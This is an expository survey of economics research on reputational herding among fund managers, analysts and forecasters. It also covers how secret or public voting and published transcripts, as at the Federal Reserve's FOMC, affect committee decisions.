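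A more serious limit of Hörner and Onuchic's argument for honesty is that it requires the quack to know nothing relevant that the expert doesn't. The quack can have a blurred version of the expert's evidence, but the argument doesn't apply if each has separate evidence, as two analysts with different sources would. Also, if the quack may hear the expert before speaking, a judge whose own estimate is fairly precise will identify the expert less often than if both spoke at once.

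## Herding by fund managers, analysts and forecasters

Many professionals decide after seeing what others have done. Fund managers know roughly what other funds hold, and analysts can read each other's forecasts before publishing their own. A manager who buys what her rivals have bought may be protecting her reputation, learning from them, or reacting to the same news.

If interest rates jump, many funds will sell shares, because shares have become a worse investment. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) calls this "spurious" herding, because each fund would have sold whatever the others did. A manager herds intentionally only if seeing other people's choices changes her own.

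### Copying people who may know something

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how investors who care only about profit can end up copying each other, which economists call statistical herding.

Suppose investors decide in turn whether to put their own money into a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each has private evidence that is right 65 per cent of the time. They can see earlier investors' decisions, but not the evidence behind them. Angela goes first, has favourable evidence and invests. Bob, who is second, can tell from her decision that her evidence was favourable. If his own is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

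If Bob invests too, Claire should invest whatever her evidence. Unfavourable evidence would only cancel out Angela's, and Bob's was probably favourable given that he invested, so the project would still be 55 per cent likely to succeed. The next investor therefore learns nothing from Claire's decision, and he and everyone after him will invest for the same reason.

By the same reasoning, herds that form in this way are wrong about 31 per cent of the time. An investor acting alone would be wrong 35 per cent of the time, so the others' evidence hardly helps. Yet a hundred investors who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong. Claire isn't pandering, because a client who knew what she knew would want her to invest. Later investors lose out because they never find out what she saw.

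Such herds are fragile because everyone in them knows they are based on a few early decisions, so a little public news can reverse them. The argument also applies imperfectly to stock markets, because early buyers push up the price and leave less profit for those who copy them.

### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy each other even when this hurts their clients.

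Suppose Angela and Bob now invest other people's money and want only to seem able. Half of managers are able and have evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. The rest have evidence that is right 50 per cent of the time, so the average is 65 per cent, as before. Nobody knows who is able. Employers see what each manager decides and, later, whether the project succeeds.

Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers' evidence is related. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding* that able managers see "a piece of the same truth", while the others see unrelated noise. When a project fails for reasons nobody could have foreseen, able managers are wrong together. In the simplest version of the model, two able managers always see the same evidence.

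Angela has invested, but Bob's evidence is unfavourable. The two signals cancel out, so he gives the project an even chance. If employers expect him to follow his own evidence, their belief that he is able will move from 50 per cent to:

| | The project succeeds | The project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bob invests, like Angela | 65 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Bob stays out | 13 per cent | 53 per cent |

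On average, Bob can expect 56 per cent if he copies Angela and 33 per cent if he doesn't. Disagreeing with her counts against him in itself, because two able managers never disagree. If they both invest and the project fails, he loses only 4 points, because the failure may have been one that able managers couldn't avoid. Economists call this sharing the blame.

So Bob invests whatever his evidence shows. Employers realise this and learn nothing from his decision, so his reputation stays at 50 per cent. That is better than the 33 per cent he could expect if he stayed out and they took that as a sign of unfavourable evidence.

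Suppose the project earns 1 million if it succeeds and loses 1.2 million if it fails. Angela was right to invest, since her evidence made success 65 per cent likely. Bob's evidence lowers that to 50 per cent, so by investing he loses his clients 100,000 on average. He would have stayed out if the money were his own.

The order of decisions matters, because if Bob had to decide before he knew what Angela had done, his evidence would be his best guide both to the project and to her choice. He could expect to keep his reputation at 50 per cent by following it, but only at 36 per cent by going against it.

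### Why the evidence need not be related

Scharfstein and Stein thought their result required able managers' mistakes to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, that the requirement holds only in a special case.

The special case comes from another of Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions, that able and less able managers are equally likely to receive favourable evidence. In the example, this holds only if the project starts with an even chance of success. With those odds and unrelated evidence, employers will think Bob is 62 per cent likely to be able if his choice proves right and 29 per cent likely if it proves wrong. When his evidence contradicts Angela's, he expects their estimate to average 45 per cent whether or not he copies her. If the managers' evidence is related, copying becomes the better choice, which is why related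 evidence looked essential to herding.

Suppose the project was 55 per cent likely to succeed from the start. Angela's evidence and Bob's again cancel out, so the chance stays at 55 per cent. Bob can expect a reputation of 47 per cent if he invests and 43 per cent if he stays out, so he copies Angela even though their evidence is unrelated.

Once Angela has invested, everyone thinks the project is 69 per cent likely to succeed. Bob's evidence is right only 65 per cent of the time, so it can't outweigh that opinion. He faces the same difficulty as the analyst whose client already had a firm opinion, except that a colleague has just created the opinion he panders to.

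Reputational concerns can also reduce herding. Suppose the project had an even chance of success at the start, and success would earn more than failure would lose. If Bob were investing his own money, he would copy Angela whatever his evidence. If he cared only about his reputation, and each manager's evidence was unrelated to the others', he could act on his own evidence, and later managers would learn what he had seen.

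Related evidence matters more when managers have some idea of their own ability. Suppose the project starts with an even chance of success and some managers have had a private hint that they are promising. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, if able managers see the same evidence, a promising manager will contradict Angela only if the hint makes him at least two thirds likely to be able. If their evidence is unrelated, he will contradict her at 55 per cent. A manager whose likelihood of being able is between these two figures copies her only to share the blame.

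Reputational herding can be hard to recognise in practice. Analysts' errors tend to be related, but Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that herding can produce related errors even if the analysts started with unrelated evidence. Related errors therefore don't necessarily mean that able analysts see the same evidence.

### Who loses their job for being different

Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that researchers can rarely tell from records of trades and prices why anyone traded. Some have instead studied whether people with more to lose from a bad reputation behave differently, and whether employers punish them for standing out.

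Chevalier and Ellison's *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999) followed 453 managers who had sole charge of American growth or growth-and-income funds in the early 1990s. It counted a manager as having lost her job if she left her fund and then either disappeared from the industry's database or managed less money. By this measure, about 15 per cent of managers lost their jobs each year. Trailing the market by ten percentage points raised the chance of job loss by about 7 points for a manager of average age (44) and by 14 points for one ten years younger.

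Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether managers were judged on their choices as well as their results. One of their measures was how far a fund's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds. They estimated that a manager with a distinctly unusual mix (one standard deviation further from the norm than average) was more likely to lose her job than a manager with the same returns and a typical mix, by the following number of percentage points:

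| | She trailed the market | She beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The differences for managers who beat the market are small enough to be due to chance, but those for managers who trailed it are large compared with the usual risk of 15 per cent.

Younger managers also took fewer chances. A manager ten years younger than average had a mix of industries about 11 per cent closer to the norm, and took less of the risk that comes from picking particular shares rather than following the market. Younger managers had another reason to be cautious, because for those under 45, falling further behind the market sharply increased the risk of losing their job, while getting further ahead of it reduced that risk only slightly.

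This is good evidence that fund companies judge young managers partly on what they buy. It is weaker evidence that the managers ignored what they knew, because Chevalier and Ellison could not see the managers' private information. Young managers may have had fewer good reasons to invest differently. Older managers are also the ones who kept their jobs, and companies may have allowed them more freedom because they had earned it.

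Fund companies may have had other reasons to punish unusual choices. A company that sells a "growth" fund has more or less promised its customers a certain kind of investment, and they may object if they get something else. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, left in 1996 after the press criticised him for buying so many technology shares and then for moving into cash and bonds. He had trailed the market by six points that year, but his overall record was outstanding. The *New York Times* wrote that his problem was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

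Fund companies may fire managers mainly to please customers. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that replacing a manager after a bad year roughly halved the withdrawals that would otherwise have followed, although their estimates were not very precise. A manager who fears being fired for this reason still worries about her reputation, but more with customers than with her employer.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts of companies' profits. They were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when those forecasts were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

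An analyst who publishes late can see what others think, but she may wait to learn from them as well as to hide among them. The penalty for bold forecasts is clearer evidence of reputational concerns, since it remains after allowing for accuracy. But employers may dislike some bold forecasts for commercial reasons. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Optimism mattered even more for analysts covering shares that their own firms had helped to sell. An unusually gloomy forecast could therefore damage an analyst's career by upsetting a client, even if no one doubted her ability.

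Evidence about performance and herding is mixed too. John Graham's 1999 study of investment newsletters found that a better past record made herding less likely, according to the review *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011). Successful writers may have had less to fear, or they may have had better evidence of their own and so less reason to copy. In mutual funds, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* links a higher risk of losing one's job to less risk-taking relative to other funds. But managers who had done much worse or much better than their peers took more risk. A manager who expects to be fired has little to lose by gambling, like an official who is behind in the polls.

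### Forecasters who move away from the crowd

Standing out may be the safer way for economic forecasters to make a career. Lamont's 1995 working paper, *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied the forecasts that *Business Week* magazine published at the end of each year. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) reports that the forecasts covered 1971 to 1992 and came from 118 economists and 15 computer models. Economists' growth forecasts were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for each extra ten years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3 per cent. The bolder forecasts were also less accurate.

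Lamont reasoned that age shouldn't matter if forecasters cared only about accuracy. The pattern seems to fit the theory that people conform early in their careers and posture once they are established, but most of the change came from 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves and presumably wanted publicity. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little as they got older. Eleven people are too few to show much about careers in general, and those who start their own firms may have been bolder anyway.

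Publicity tends to go to the best forecaster, which creates a different incentive from wanting to seem competent. Suppose ten forecasters compete for a prize that is shared equally by those who are right. Nine predict growth of 3 per cent. The tenth also thinks 3 per cent is most likely, with a 40 per cent chance, and gives 4 per cent a 15 per cent chance. If she predicts 3, she has a 40 per cent chance of winning a tenth of the prize, so on average she can expect 4 per cent of it. If she predicts 4, she can expect 15 per cent of it, so she does better with the forecast she thinks is less likely.

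Marinovic and colleagues combine this contest with the reputational motive, which pulls forecasts towards what everyone already expects. They then estimate which is stronger from *Business Week* forecasts for 1972 to 2004. Each forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − α) × public expectation + α × private signal

Marinovic and colleagues estimate that an honest forecaster would give her own evidence about growth a weight (α) of 0.13, because that evidence is poor. The forecasters in the survey gave theirs a weight of about 0.27. If the public expected growth of 3 per cent and a forecaster's own evidence pointed to 5, an honest forecast would be about 3.3 per cent, but the surveyed forecasters typically predicted 3.5. Marinovic and colleagues could not rule out that forecasters cared only about the contest and not about reputation in the narrower sense.

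With these numbers, two honest forecasters whose private evidence differed by two percentage points would publish forecasts only about a quarter of a point apart, so bunching is poor evidence of herding. A better test is whether a forecaster's errors are predictable. If she leans too far towards the consensus, her forecasts above it will tend to turn out too low. If she exaggerates her differences from the consensus, those forecasts will tend to turn out too high, as they did in *Business Week*.

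Similar tests on financial analysts have given mixed results. Marinovic and colleagues report that Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati found anti-herding in 2006. The 2006 test assumes that an honest forecast is as likely to prove too high as too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. Qi Chen and Wei Jiang also found that analysts gave their own information too much weight. But Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim found in 2010 that share prices react more to recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if most analysts herd and investors know it.

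So fund companies and brokers may punish young employees for standing out, while the analysts who survive still exaggerate. Analysts also compete for rankings and bonuses. Using data from 1991 to 2007, Yin and Zhang found that analysts who were behind partway through the competition were more likely to become bolder in the rest of it, especially near the end. Their bolder forecasts were less informative than those of analysts who were ahead, which suggests that many were gambling.

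Forecasters may also exaggerate without a strategic motive, because they overestimate the quality of their own evidence and so give it too much weight. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to news. If they do so because they misjudge the news, they would exaggerate even if their forecasts were anonymous.

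### Hiding names and holdings

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing what people say in public with what they say when nobody will judge them. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, comes close to the second case. It publishes forecasts under code numbers instead of names, partly so that economists can give their real expectations without worrying about being wrong.

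*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, repeated Lamont's test on this survey and contradicted his results. If forecasters become bolder with experience only when their names are attached, publicity is a likely cause. But the two surveys may differ in other ways, including who takes part.

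Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in an anonymous survey were even further apart than those in a survey that published names. If forecasters were honest when anonymous and exaggerated in public to win attention, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together. Marinovic and colleagues' theory makes no prediction about anonymous surveys. Anonymous forecasters may exaggerate too, perhaps because they are overconfident.

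Anonymity may also affect forecasts less than it seems to. People in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication. Writing a second forecast takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice if it differed from the published one. A better test would compare each person's public and anonymous forecasts for the same year, so that differences between the two groups of forecasters could not explain the result.

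Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reported in 1992 that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Prat suggested that this might be partly because pension fund sponsors question their managers. But the two kinds of fund also have different clients, who hire managers in different ways, and the officials who choose a pension fund's managers may themselves want a choice that they can defend. It isn't possible to tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from closer monitoring.

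Rules that make funds publish their holdings more often give clients more to judge and rival managers more to copy. If funds became more alike after such a change, a researcher would need to know whether managers were trying to please clients or learning from rivals. Bikhchandani and Sharma think managers seldom learn about each other's trades in individual shares quickly enough to copy them, so they expect intentional herding to be more common at the level of whole industries or countries.

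A delay before publication, like the sixty days that regulators proposed, would help to distinguish statistical herding from concern for reputation. If managers still moved towards conventional portfolios, the first explanation would be unlikely and the second much more likely.

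## Secret and public voting in committees: models and laboratory tests

Groups such as central bank boards, courts and promotion panels make many important decisions, and outsiders who want to judge one member have to work out what she contributed. They may see only the group's decision, or also how each member voted, or even the discussion in which members shared what they knew and how sure they were. Before 1993, for example, the US central bank's rate-setting committee published members' votes but not transcripts of their discussions.

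### When only the decision is public

Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to adopt a reform. As with Angela and Bob, half of members are able and have evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, the rest have evidence that is right half the time, and nobody knows who is able. Outsiders assume that each member votes on her own evidence, and they later learn whether the decision was right. If they could see her vote, they would think a member was 62 per cent likely to be able if she voted correctly and 29 per cent likely if she didn't. If they see only the decision, their estimate for each member depends on the voting rule:

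| | All three must agree to the reform | Two votes are enough |
|---|---|---|
| They adopt it, rightly | 62 per cent | 55 per cent |
| They adopt it, wrongly | 29 per cent | 38 per cent |
| They reject it, rightly | 51 per cent | 55 per cent |
| They reject it, wrongly | 46 per cent | 38 per cent |

When the reform needs all three votes, outsiders who see it adopted know that everyone voted for it, so each member gets full credit or full blame. A single vote against it is enough to reject it, so outsiders can't tell who was responsible for a rejection, and each member loses only 4 points if the rejection was wrong.

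Suppose a member's vote will settle the matter and, after hearing her colleagues, she thinks the reform is 55 per cent likely to be right. If both errors are equally harmful, she should vote for it. But she can expect a reputation of 47 per cent if the committee adopts it and 48 per cent if it doesn't, so she blocks it. Her reputation would give her a reason to support it only if she were at least 58 per cent sure it was right. If two votes were enough, adoption and rejection would carry the same credit for being right and the same blame for being wrong, so she would want only to be right.

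Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, finds that members of secretive committees tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often, which adds to the rule's bias against reform. The effect disappears when outsiders can see individual votes, so open committees adopt more reforms.

In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022) summarise Levy's argument that public voting tempts able members to posture by voting against the prior too often, and that secrecy removes this temptation. Levy concludes that a secret procedure with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than an open one.

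### Why committees close ranks

In the three-member example, the lean reverses if outsiders never learn whether the decision was right. If the reform starts with an even chance of being right and needs all three votes, adopting it raises each member's reputation to 57 per cent, and rejecting it lowers that reputation to 49 per cent. Adoption shows that all three members agreed, and agreement is a sign of ability, as it was for Angela and Bob.

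Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, study this case with two members and a project that everyone initially expects to do more harm than good. An able member's evidence is always right and a less able member's is worthless, but neither member knows which type she is. The committee should go ahead only if both have favourable evidence. Suppose half of members are able and outsiders expect the committee to follow this rule. They will then think each member 60 per cent likely to be able if the project goes ahead, and 45 per cent likely if it doesn't.

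When their evidence conflicts, the members therefore gain about 15 points of reputation by going ahead anyway. According to Visser and Swank's formula, they will sometimes do so if both value being known for certain as able, rather than as not able, at more than about seven times the project's expected loss. They can't do it every time, because rejection would then become the better sign of agreement. The distortion disappears in larger committees with an odd number of members if the right rule is to go ahead whenever most of the evidence is favourable, because going ahead and rejecting the project then show equal agreement on average.

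Members who care more about their reputations than other members do also have a reason to exaggerate in the discussion. Visser and Swank relate this to the American decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The CIA officials who had developed the plan described it too favourably to President Kennedy's advisers. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who attended the meetings, later admitted that he had hesitated to object for fear of seeming presumptuous.

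Requiring unanimity helps if members can't distort their evidence, because it gives the deciding vote to whoever cares least about reputation. If they can distort it, unanimity may lead to worse decisions, because a member with unusually little concern for reputation will get exaggerated reports from everyone else and learn to ignore them. The committee may do better under a rule that gives the deciding vote to someone more like the majority, who will get more truthful reports even though she is more tempted to misuse them.

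Members also gain by hiding their disagreements. If outsiders learned that the two members' evidence had conflicted, they would think each only 33 per cent likely to be able, compared with 60 per cent if it had agreed. Even a member who lost the argument is better off pretending that everyone agreed. Visser and Swank conclude that members will conceal differences in their votes as well as in their views, so outsiders can learn little about the discussion from a record of unanimous votes. Swank, Swank and Visser (2008), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts who must publish verbatim transcripts will hold pre-meetings in private, so publishing the discussion may only move it elsewhere.

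Some members do want outsiders to see them dissent. Visser and Swank give the examples of an academic adviser who wants to look independent and a representative who must show her division that she followed its instructions.

### Members with interests of their own

The members of these committees agree on what a good decision is. Mattozzi and Nakaguma add members who each favour one option for private reasons. Some members know which option is right, and the rest have no information about it. The committee decides by simple majority, and anyone may abstain. Each member wants the committee to be right, and also wants to get their favourite option and to seem competent.

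An uninformed member with a small bias does best to abstain, because her vote could cancel out an informed member's. Suppose a committee has three members, each with an even chance of being informed. If only informed members vote, the committee is right 94 per cent of the time, because it errs only when nobody is informed and the tie-breaking coin toss picks the wrong option. If uninformed members vote for their favourites, it is right 84 per cent of the time, and if informed members do so too, it is right only half the time.

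Public voting pushes uninformed members to vote with their biases, since abstaining would show that they know nothing. It also pushes informed members to vote for the right option despite their biases, since outsiders will eventually learn what it was. Secret voting is better when biases are small, because informed members then vote correctly even in secret, but public voting is better when biases are large, because uninformed members then follow their biases even in secret.

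Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested secret and public voting in 2021 with 216 students at the University of Bologna, who made decisions in groups of three over 30 paid rounds. Every member earned 10 points if the group chose the right colour. A member earned another 1 point (small bias) or 14 points (large bias) if the group chose the colour she had been told to favour. She also earned 1 point for voting correctly under "secret" voting, or 9 points under "public" voting.

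| Percentage of | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed members who abstained (small bias) | 50 | 22 |
| Right decisions (small bias) | 85 | 84 |
| Informed members who voted correctly against their own bias (large bias) | 41 | 79 |
| Right decisions (large bias) | 66 | 78 |

Members responded to publicity as the theory predicts. Publicity clearly improved decisions when biases were large. When biases were small, secrecy had an advantage only in the last five rounds, when groups were right 89 per cent of the time under secret voting and 77 per cent under public voting. This may be partly because abstaining makes sense for an uninformed member only if she expects other uninformed members to abstain too, which takes time to learn. Some uninformed members also voted against their own bias, presumably on a hunch.

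The experiment had no observers and used a reward for a correct vote in place of reputation. It therefore shows how people respond to such a reward, but not whether real audiences provide one. The response also depended on more than the size of the reward. In an earlier version that paid nothing for a correct vote under secrecy, 22 per cent of informed members with a large bias against the right option voted for it. Paying 1 point for a correct vote raised this to 41 per cent, although these members could still gain 14 points by getting their favourite colour. Mattozzi and Nakaguma suggest that the tiny payment nudged members towards doing the right thing for the group.

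Their basic model of secret voting assumes that outsiders see how many votes each option received. If outsiders see only the decision, an uninformed member has even more reason to abstain, because her reputation then depends on whether the committee is right.

### Fear of blame

Committee members may worry less about seeming competent than about making an enemy. *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) studies committees whose members dislike being blamed by someone with a stake in the outcome, such as a candidate for promotion.

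Suppose three academics assess a candidate's research, teaching and service. Each sees and cares about only one of these, which she scores between −1 and 1, with all scores equally likely. A score of zero means that promoting the candidate is no better than leaving the post as it is. Promotion needs all three votes. Without any pressure, each academic votes yes if her score is above zero, so only one candidate in eight succeeds. Many candidates who are excellent overall fail because of one slightly weak score. By Name-Correa and Yildirim's formula, the university would do best if members accepted scores down to −0.5, which would promote 42 per cent of candidates. Some fear of blame therefore helps by making members less willing to veto.

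How much blame they fear depends on what the candidate can see. If each member votes yes half the time, there are eight equally likely combinations of votes. Seven lead to rejection, and each member has voted no in four of those seven. A rejected candidate who sees only the decision will therefore think each member 57 per cent likely to have voted against him. If he sees the individual votes, he knows who voted against him. If he sees only the tally and it shows one vote against him, he will think there is a one-third chance that any particular member cast it.

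The table shows how many candidates the committee would promote at three strengths of blame, which is measured on the same scale as the scores. The bold figure in each row marks the arrangement with the best results for the university.

| Cost of certain blame | Votes public | Only the tally public | Only the decision public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **35 per cent** | 21 per cent | 17 per cent |
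| 0.6 | 69 per cent | **35 per cent** | 27 per cent |
| 1.2 | 100 per cent | 53 per cent | **43 per cent** |

So the best choice shifts from public to secret voting as members care more about blame. At the highest level of concern, a committee that votes publicly is useless because it promotes everyone.

The benefit of pressure depends on the voting rule. If two votes were enough for promotion, members would already be lenient enough without pressure. Pressure to say yes could then only lead to too many promotions, so secrecy would always be better. The benefit also shrinks when members care about the whole candidate and not just their own part, because they are then less inclined to veto a good one.

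Name-Correa and Yildirim find that committee members, if asked before they knew anything about the candidate, would support public voting whenever it improved decisions. Each member would dislike the pressure it put on her but would benefit from the pressure it put on her colleagues.

### Testing three levels of openness

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested what happens when committee members have to pool their evidence while someone watches. The participants were 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, two voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, with both colours equally likely. The group's decision was blue unless both voted for red. A quarter of voters knew the jar's colour. The rest saw one ball drawn from the jar, and the ball's colour matched the jar's 55 per cent of the time. Voters knew which of these two types they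 were.

The two voters told each other which colour they had seen, had 90 seconds to chat, and then voted. A third student, the observer, learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Voters earned more when the observer's estimate for them was higher, and the observer earned more for accurate estimates.

The observer saw only the group's decision under secrecy, the decision and the votes in a middle condition, and the discussion as well under full openness. Fehrler and Hughes expected voters to share everything in the first two conditions, so that a poorly informed voter would defer to a well-informed one. Under full openness, they expected nobody to admit to being poorly informed. They also expected poorly informed voters to stick to the colour they had first announced, even if they no longer believed it, because a well-informed voter would never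 need to change her mind. Gersen and Stephenson's administrator kept a policy she had come to doubt for the same reason.

The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions, with the theory's prediction in brackets:

| | Only the decision seen | Votes seen | Votes and discussion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jar was blue | 28 (25) | 16 (25) | 16 (11) |
| The jar was red | 26 (25) | 46 (25) | 51 (56) |
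| All jars | 27 (25) | 31 (25) | 33 (34) |

Full openness changed the kind of mistake groups made more than the number of mistakes. Groups that should have chosen red failed to do so twice as often as under secrecy, because two voters who each stick to their own evidence seldom agree. For the same reason, groups wrongly chose red less often. Both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the difference between the overall error rates of 27 and 33 per cent is less certain, since each figure has a standard error of about three points. By Fehrler and Hughes's formula, an organisation might prefer openness if wrongly abandoning the status quo were more than about 2.2 times as harmful as wrongly keeping it.

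The discussions changed as predicted, but not completely. Under secrecy, 92 per cent of voters said how well informed they were, and almost all told the truth. Under full openness, only about half did so at all. Of those who did, four fifths claimed to be well informed, and 51 per cent of these claims were lies. One voter wrote to another that "you can really give up on the chat."

Yet voters revealed more than the theory predicted. Three quarters of them were poorly informed, so 75 per cent of claims to be well informed would have been false if such claims had meant nothing. The actual share was lower. The theory also predicted that, under full openness, poorly informed voters would never switch when their partner claimed to know that the jar was the other colour, but 47 per cent did, compared with all of them under secrecy. One reason is probably that some people dislike lying. Switching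 also cost little, about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, partly because observers were too generous to voters who changed their minds and ended up right.

The most surprising result was that publishing votes but not discussion, which was predicted to do no harm, produced nearly as many errors as publishing everything. The problem was that 19 per cent of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the colour they had seen. They risked little, because observers judged each voter on her own vote and took almost no account of whether the group was right. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that these voters were trying to set themselves apart from poorly informed ones. The prediction had assumed that voters would settle on the equilibrium in which they share the most information, but in the model well-informed voters do better in other equilibria. Mattozzi and Nakaguma find the same temptation in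 a version of their model with private discussion, where competent members may withhold what they know from colleagues and then vote correctly themselves.

### Why the results conflict

Levy finds that secrecy protects the status quo when change needs extra votes, whereas Fehrler and Hughes find that openness does. The results probably differ because the members in Levy's model can't talk to each other before voting. When members can talk, secrecy lets one who knows that change is right persuade one who doesn't. Under such a voting rule, secrecy may therefore have opposite effects in committees that deliberate and in those that only vote.

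The effect of transparency also depends on whether members know their own ability. Fehrler and Hughes point out that if they don't, as in Visser and Swank's model, full openness should do at least as well as secrecy. Once a member has announced her view in public, her reputation depends on whether that view was right, so she can change her vote without harming it.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma, like Name-Correa and Yildirim, favour public votes when members are strongly biased, but their models differ on what happens as pressure grows. In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model, outsiders learn which option was right and give credit for correct votes, so a greater concern for reputation makes informed members more likely to vote correctly. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, the candidate resents every vote against him, justified or not, so too much pressure makes members approve anything. A committee that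 publishes its votes therefore needs to consider whether readers will judge members by results or by which side they took.

In all these models, members receive their evidence without effort. Gersbach and Hahn (2012), in *Information acquisition and transparency in committees*, instead model members who must work to become informed. They find that members work harder when the committee is open, which makes correct decisions more likely. Students in the Zurich experiment simply saw their information on a screen, so the results could not show whether harder work would make up for the loss of candour under openness.

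## What changed when real bodies opened their records

Researchers can seldom compare what officials say in private with what they say in public, because hardly anyone records the private talk. The US Federal Reserve is an exception. Its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes, but in October 1993, during a dispute with Congress over secrecy, most of them learned that the staff had first typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, with a five-year delay. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

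### Less dissent at the Federal Reserve

In the policy part of each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and then the 12 with a vote that year voted. Meade (2005) coded what members said at the 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Only 7.5 per cent of official votes went against the proposal, but in discussion members disagreed with it about 30 per cent of the time.

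Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to compare meetings before and after the discovery. After 1993, members were less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposal, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The same test showed no effect on formal votes, which the transcripts should not have affected because the Fed had always published them.

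The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, tabulated Meade's data for voting members only, leaving out 1993. There were 325 opinions in the first period and 320 in the second:

| Number of members who | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke against the proposal: governors | 17 | 5 |
| Spoke against the proposal: regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
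| Voted against the proposal: governors | 16 | 2 |
| Voted against the proposal: regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

Votes against the proposal fell even more steeply than spoken objections. The transcripts cannot have caused that directly, so part of the fall in spoken dissent probably had other causes too, such as Greenspan's growing authority. The second period does not seem to have been easier for monetary policy, since the committee changed the rate ten times, compared with five in the first.

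Swank and colleagues think the debate moved from the recorded meetings to private conversations beforehand. The governors work in the same building in Washington, while the presidents run regional Reserve Banks around the country. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan at first called on each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Later he did this at a board meeting the day before, where the governors questioned each other freely. The presidents took no part, which would explain why spoken dissent fell by 71 per cent among governors and only 29 per cent among presidents. But Meyer arrived three years after the change, so we can't tell from his account whether these conversations began because of the transcripts.

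Whatever the cause, the governors continued to dissent rarely. According to Calomiris (2020), they cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of the 76 between 1994 and 2013.

### Better preparation or more caution

Publication may also have made members work harder, as Holmström's theory of career concerns predicts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts. They used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and measures how much of each speech goes to each topic.

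In the policy discussion, members spoke about 30 per cent more words after 1993, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, so the discussion became more like a series of speeches. We can't tell from this comparison whether career concerns were responsible, because other things changed at about the same time. For example, the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions.

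Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans, which cancelled out anything that affected all members equally. If reputation matters most early in a career, newcomers should have reacted more strongly. The researchers also analyzed two parts of the meeting separately. Members prepare for the discussion of the economy over several weeks, so extra effort should show up there. In the policy discussion, they must respond to a proposal from the chairman, so they would be tempted to agree with him.

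The table gives the change after 1993 for a member with 20 fewer years' experience at the Fed, relative to the veteran:

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | up 48 per cent | up 78 per cent |
| Statements made | no clear change | down 34 per cent |
| Questions asked | no clear change | down 52 per cent |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | down 1 to 7 per cent | up 5.5 per cent on one measure of three |
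| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not estimated | up 3.5 per cent |

In the first discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that others had not. In the second, they said less and kept to the common agenda. Hansen and colleagues interpret the first pattern as discipline and the second as conformity, which is close to reputational herding.

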